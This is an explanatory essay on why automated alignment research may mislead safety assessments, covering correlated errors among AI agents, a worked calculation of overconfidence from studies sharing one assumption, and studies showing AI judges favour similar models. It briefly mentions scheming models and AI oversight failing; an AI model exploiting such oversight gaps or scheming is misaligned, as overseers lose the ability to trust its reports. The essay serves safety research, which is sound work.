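An overall safety assessment is a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. A company deciding whether to release a model has to base this judgement on the combined results of many audits and experiments, any of which could have missed something. If AI agents produce most of the evidence, a bias they share can affect all of it at once.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, for this reason, people could deploy a dangerous model in good faith. The paper is by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It considers a plan in which each generation of agents does the research used to decide whether the next generation is safe. It assumes the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), so the argument doesn't depend on deliberate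 sabotage.

### Why honest research could still mislead

Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do catastrophic harm and see what happens. They instead study proxies, such as honesty tests, models with planted faults and probes of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how much these results reveal about the behaviour they care about.

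The next premise is that people make systematic errors in some of these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues call them "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear standard of success and human opinion about them is unreliable. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely but wrongly believed carried light waves. Training agents on human approval can't fix judgements like this, because it rewards errors that reviewers miss as much as correct answers.

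The agents' errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of an agent have the same weights and training data, and their studies may share methods and reviewers. Even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly, anyone who combines the studies as if they were independent will be overconfident.

Most sciences eventually recover from mistakes like these because later results expose them. With a safety assessment, the result that exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe caused by the deployed model.

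Hypothesis bias directly supports only the premise about correlated errors. Agents that think of the same explanations first will run similar experiments and leave the same alternatives untested. In both of Anthropic's studies, unguided agents converged on a few kinds of method. The need for proxies and the lack of a safe second chance would remain even if agents considered every possible explanation. The unreliability of human judgement is also mostly separate from hypothesis bias, although a reviewer who can't think of an alternative explanation won't ask why a study ignored it.

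Human research has many of these problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents, partly because of the volume of work. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is in a test. Much of the evidence on hypothesis bias suggests the opposite danger, that agents may make the same mistakes as people. For example, language models share the adult preference for "or" rules over "and" rules, and a human reviewer could miss a resulting mistake because they would have made it themselves.

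Some evidence suggests that reviewers struggle to tell good analyses from bad ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents analysed an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already studied. The agents reached opposing conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. The data may allow several defensible analyses, so the reviewers weren't necessarily wrong. But someone who saw only one of these reports would have had little warning that an equally respectable report reached the opposite conclusion.

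### Ten studies that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. They don't quantify the effect of sharing a theory, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be.

Suppose ten studies test a model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and all ten rely on the same assumption. If the assumption is true, each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 when the model is safe and 0.3 when it isn't. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is safe. All ten studies report "safe".

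Take one study first. If the model is unsafe, the chance of a "safe" report is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.36, or 2.5. An assessor who treats the ten studies as independent raises this ratio to the tenth power and gets odds of about 9,500 to 1 that the model is safe.

The mistake is to include the chance of a false assumption separately in each study, as though the assumption could fail for one and hold for the next. It is either true for all ten or false for all ten, so the correct probabilities are:

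P(ten "safe" reports | safe) = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

P(ten "safe" reports | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349

The correct odds are therefore only about 10 to 1. Nearly all of the second probability comes from the case where the assumption is false, and more studies of the same kind don't help rule out that case.

| Studies reporting "safe" | Odds if treated as independent | Correct odds |
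|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 39 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 9,500 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 91 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The first four studies are useful, and the rest add almost nothing. Adding one study that had the same error rates but didn't depend on the assumption would triple the odds to 30 to 1. If the ten studies had been split into two groups of five, each with its own assumption and the same 10% risk that it was false, the odds would have been about 93 to 1. If testing the original assumption reduced the chance that it is false to 1%, the odds from the original ten studies would rise to about 100 to 1.

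All of this assumes that the assessor knows about the assumption. An assessor who has never thought of it will use a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 for each study and arrive at odds of 59,000 to 1. Hypothesis bias could do the most damage here, because the habits that lead agents to rely on an assumption may also keep them from listing it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several teams have measured how often different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of answers from 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the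 others. But agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because they are both right, so the team used a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

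On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong option each model chooses and how confident it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The effect remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

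These models are old, but recent ones show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right at least 91% of the time on the main test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A common way to express the loss of information is the effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

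n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which comes to 1.4 for these three. The team also made ten judges out of five small open models by prompting each model in two ways. These judges were much less accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Copies of a single model are worth even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors of two answers from the same model. By the same formula, 30 answers count as about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty research agents that run experiments should do better than this, because they get new information from the world. The result mainly applies to what they would conclude from the same evidence.

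A correlation between pairs can also hide the main danger in a safety assessment, which is that all the studies mislead at once. In the ten-study example, when the model is unsafe, the correlation between any two reports is 0.14, lower than any of the correlations above. The formula would count the ten studies as 4.4 independent ones, and an assessor who used that figure would put the odds at about 57 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The error arises because the formula describes only how much an average varies.

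*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models' errors can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. All 67 models in the study were wrong together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the share their pairwise correlations predicted. That figure comes from only 17 problems, and any of them with a wrong answer key would inflate it.

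### Whether safety techniques fail together

A developer can also use several safety techniques at once, so that one works when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much this protection depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed in the same ones.

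Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They judged that training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong supervision share six weaknesses, and that training on human feedback has five of those six. These techniques are easy to add to current training methods, which is also why they tend to fail together. By contrast, debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, seemed to complement representation engineering, which edits a model's internal representations. Between them, the two covered every condition except dangerous generalisation from training to new situations.

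This is a reasoned guess about techniques that mostly haven't been used under these conditions, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their summary table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A list of shared weaknesses also doesn't show how likely each one is to cause a failure. Still, it suggests a drawback of convergence that a benchmark score wouldn't reveal. If automated researchers keep proposing variations on the same kind of training, a developer that adopts ten of their methods may have little more protection than one method would provide.

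### How much of the work people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. On this view, many alignment studies are like ordinary experimental science, where an interpretation of one result predicts the results of other experiments that researchers can run. People have a good record of judging such work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve the evaluation of AI research in general. The automated researchers also only need to match top human experts at first, which makes their work easier to check than a superintelligence's.

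Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, where the main way to evaluate an idea is to think and argue about it. Carlsmith acknowledges that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to turn many different results into an accurate estimate of risk. That step goes wrong in the ten-study example. Carlsmith therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on much of what makes the task hard. But Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful that people can build trustworthy automated researchers without much AI help on the conceptual part, and that those researchers can then run a great many experiments on better ways to check the rest.

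Outcome-gradable problems, whose success a program can score, need even less judgement. After its first study of automated alignment researchers, Anthropic concluded that automated research "is already practical" on such problems.

This is a good reply for individual results, because nobody has to trust an agent's opinion of its own method when a separate program has scored it. But "practical" doesn't mean safe to rely on, and somebody still has to judge what the score shows about alignment. In Anthropic's second study, benchmarks and audits gave conflicting results for some of the agents' methods. Ten methods that pass similar benchmarks have the same problem as ten studies that share an assumption. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

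Assessors might also protect themselves by trusting AI-generated research less. The main harm would then be wasted research, since thousands of studies would change few minds. But a uniform discount can be too large for one study and much too small for ten. If an assessor halves the weight of every study (by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio), one study gives odds of 1.6 to 1 when the correct odds are 2.5 to 1, and ten studies give 98 to 1 when the correct odds are 10 to 1.

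### Human researchers share biases too

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human reviewers and research traditions are sources of correlated error. Doctors, physicists and alignment researchers all learn from the same textbooks as their colleagues. AI agents may therefore add no new problem, and the practical question is whether replacing many people with copies of a few models makes the correlation worse.

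*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common, because the paper measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any insight or prejudice. The human range comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. The paper also found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. The models may have inherited these biases, but five topics are too few to establish this.

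Experiments in which many analysts study the same data are closer to research. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents running on two Claude models a large stock-market dataset and six hypotheses to test. The agents disagreed because of the same sorts of choices that lead human teams to disagree, but they tried a narrower range of methods. Reviews by other AI systems barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced it, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. The resulting agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement between independent analysts would have been.

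Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result when they had agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses. The agents could search the web, and dozens of teams had already analysed this well-known dataset, so the agents may have had more examples to draw on than they would for a new alignment problem. But the study shows that agents don't always search more narrowly than people.

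Alizadeh and colleagues also found a source of correlated error other than hypothesis bias. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. If an assessor sends the same leading request to ten agents, all ten can draw the same wrong conclusion from sound analyses.

### Checks on combined evidence

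Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research on its own. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research that people finished after its training cutoff. An agent would receive the project's early notes, code and documents and continue the work. Evaluators would then compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. This would test the agent's judgement on realistic problems with known answers.

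Giving the same projects to many agents would also show how often they all go wrong together, but it would take many projects to show that shared mistakes are rare. If agents shared a serious mistake on 10% of projects, a test of 30 projects would still have a 4% chance of finding none. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 projects. Projects also become useless as tests once their results enter a model's training data. Newer models in Epoch AI's experiment appeared to have memorised the paper they were meant to match. And because people came up with the known answers, the test can't reveal explanations that both people and agents overlook.

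Using models from different companies is easier, but it helps less than one might hope. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined group's majority vote was more accurate than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on one dataset, but slightly less accurate on the other (91.5% against 93.3%). Weaker models may be most useful for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, because their disagreement can help with this even when counting their votes doesn't improve accuracy.

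Varying the assumptions instead of the models would be more direct. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the defensible ways to analyse a published study's data, and another removes invalid ones before anyone sees a result. The system then runs the rest. They tried it on ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars each. In five of the ten, the system's analyses didn't support the original paper's claim that its findings were robust. A similar check on a safety study could show whether its conclusion depends on one questionable choice, but it would miss any choice that the first agent didn't list.

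Assessors can also model the dependence explicitly. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how facts and evidence depend on one another, with a probability for each link. The ten-study calculation is a very small network of this kind, in which every report depends on both the model's safety and the shared assumption. The methods are less developed for real assessments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. It says that its rules for combining evidence assume independence and that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model.

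A network can only include assumptions that someone has identified. An assessor can allow for the others by setting aside some probability for an unlisted fault that would make every study report "safe" regardless. In the ten-study example, setting aside 5% for this, on top of the 10% for the known assumption, lowers the odds from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Even if researchers then proved that the known assumption was true, no number of similar studies could raise the odds above 20 to 1. The 5% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the probability of such a fault is zero.
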